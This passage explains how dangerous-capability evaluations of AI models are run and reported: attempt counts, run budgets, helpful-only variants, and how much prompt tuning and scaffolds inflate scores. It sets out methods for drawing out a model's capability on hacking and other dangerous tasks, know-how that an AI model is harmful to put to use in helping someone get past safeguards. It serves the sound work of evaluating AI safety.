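The same comparison lists no disclosure on these points for Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max. It dates from November 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since, so they may disclose more or less in their current system cards.

Scores are hard to compare when tests allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of independent attempts. It would succeed at least once in 41% of tests that allow 5 attempts, 72% of those that allow 12, and 99.5% of those that allow 50. A reader who sees only "solved", without the number of attempts allowed, might think the model's ability differed greatly between these tests.

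How an evaluator divides a fixed amount of time between runs can also affect what a model appears able to do. For machine-learning research tasks, the Gemini card mentions 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, but the first gives the model more fresh starts, and the second gives it more time in each run to recover from a mistake.

Helpful-only versions matter most when the ordinary model refuses tasks. If it refuses 30 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 42 of the other 70, it scores 42% overall and 60% on the tasks it attempted. Neither figure shows how many of the 30 refused tasks it could have solved, and those may well be the most dangerous. A helpful-only version can be tested on all 100. The ordinary model's score is still useful for predicting what users will get.

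The comparison lists techniques but omits how many wordings each developer tried and how much scores varied from one wording to another. "Prompt engineering" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's. A developer could disclose the hours spent and the number of versions tried without publishing a prompt that would help an attacker.

### Does heavy tuning measure the evaluator?

If a specialist spends a month on a prompt and the score doubles, the gain may seem to reflect the specialist's ability more than the model's. ARC Prize said it used a single system prompt because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build a system around it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on an environment that the harness's builders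 knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The example shows that a scaffold can contain a lot of human knowledge about a task, and that new tasks can expose this. A prompt that contains the solutions to known puzzles will fail on unknown ones, but a prompt that only keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it should still work. If tuning raises the score on unseen tasks, it has therefore done more than supply the answers.

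The score still partly reflects the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. This is appropriate when testing whether a model is dangerous, because attackers have skill too, and the EU Code tells developers to match it. It is more of a problem when people use the score to rank models, since one model may have had a better prompt-writer. Using the same plain prompt for every model doesn't fully solve this, because its author's choices also suit some models better than others.

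Evaluators can show how much tuning contributed by saving the prompt at several points, such as at the start, after 8 hours and after 40 hours, and running all three versions on the held-out tasks once tuning ends. If the scores are 40%, 52% and 54%, most of the gain came early, and a more skilled person might not add much. If they are 40%, 52% and 68%, the prompt was still improving when tuning stopped, so 68% is a poor estimate of the model's limit.

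METR suggests a more direct check, in which another team tries to improve on the result. If the second team has the same budget and reaches 55% where the first reached 54%, the score probably reflects the model's ability more than either team's skill. If the second team reaches 75%, the first team's score mostly reflected how well that team had drawn out the model's ability.
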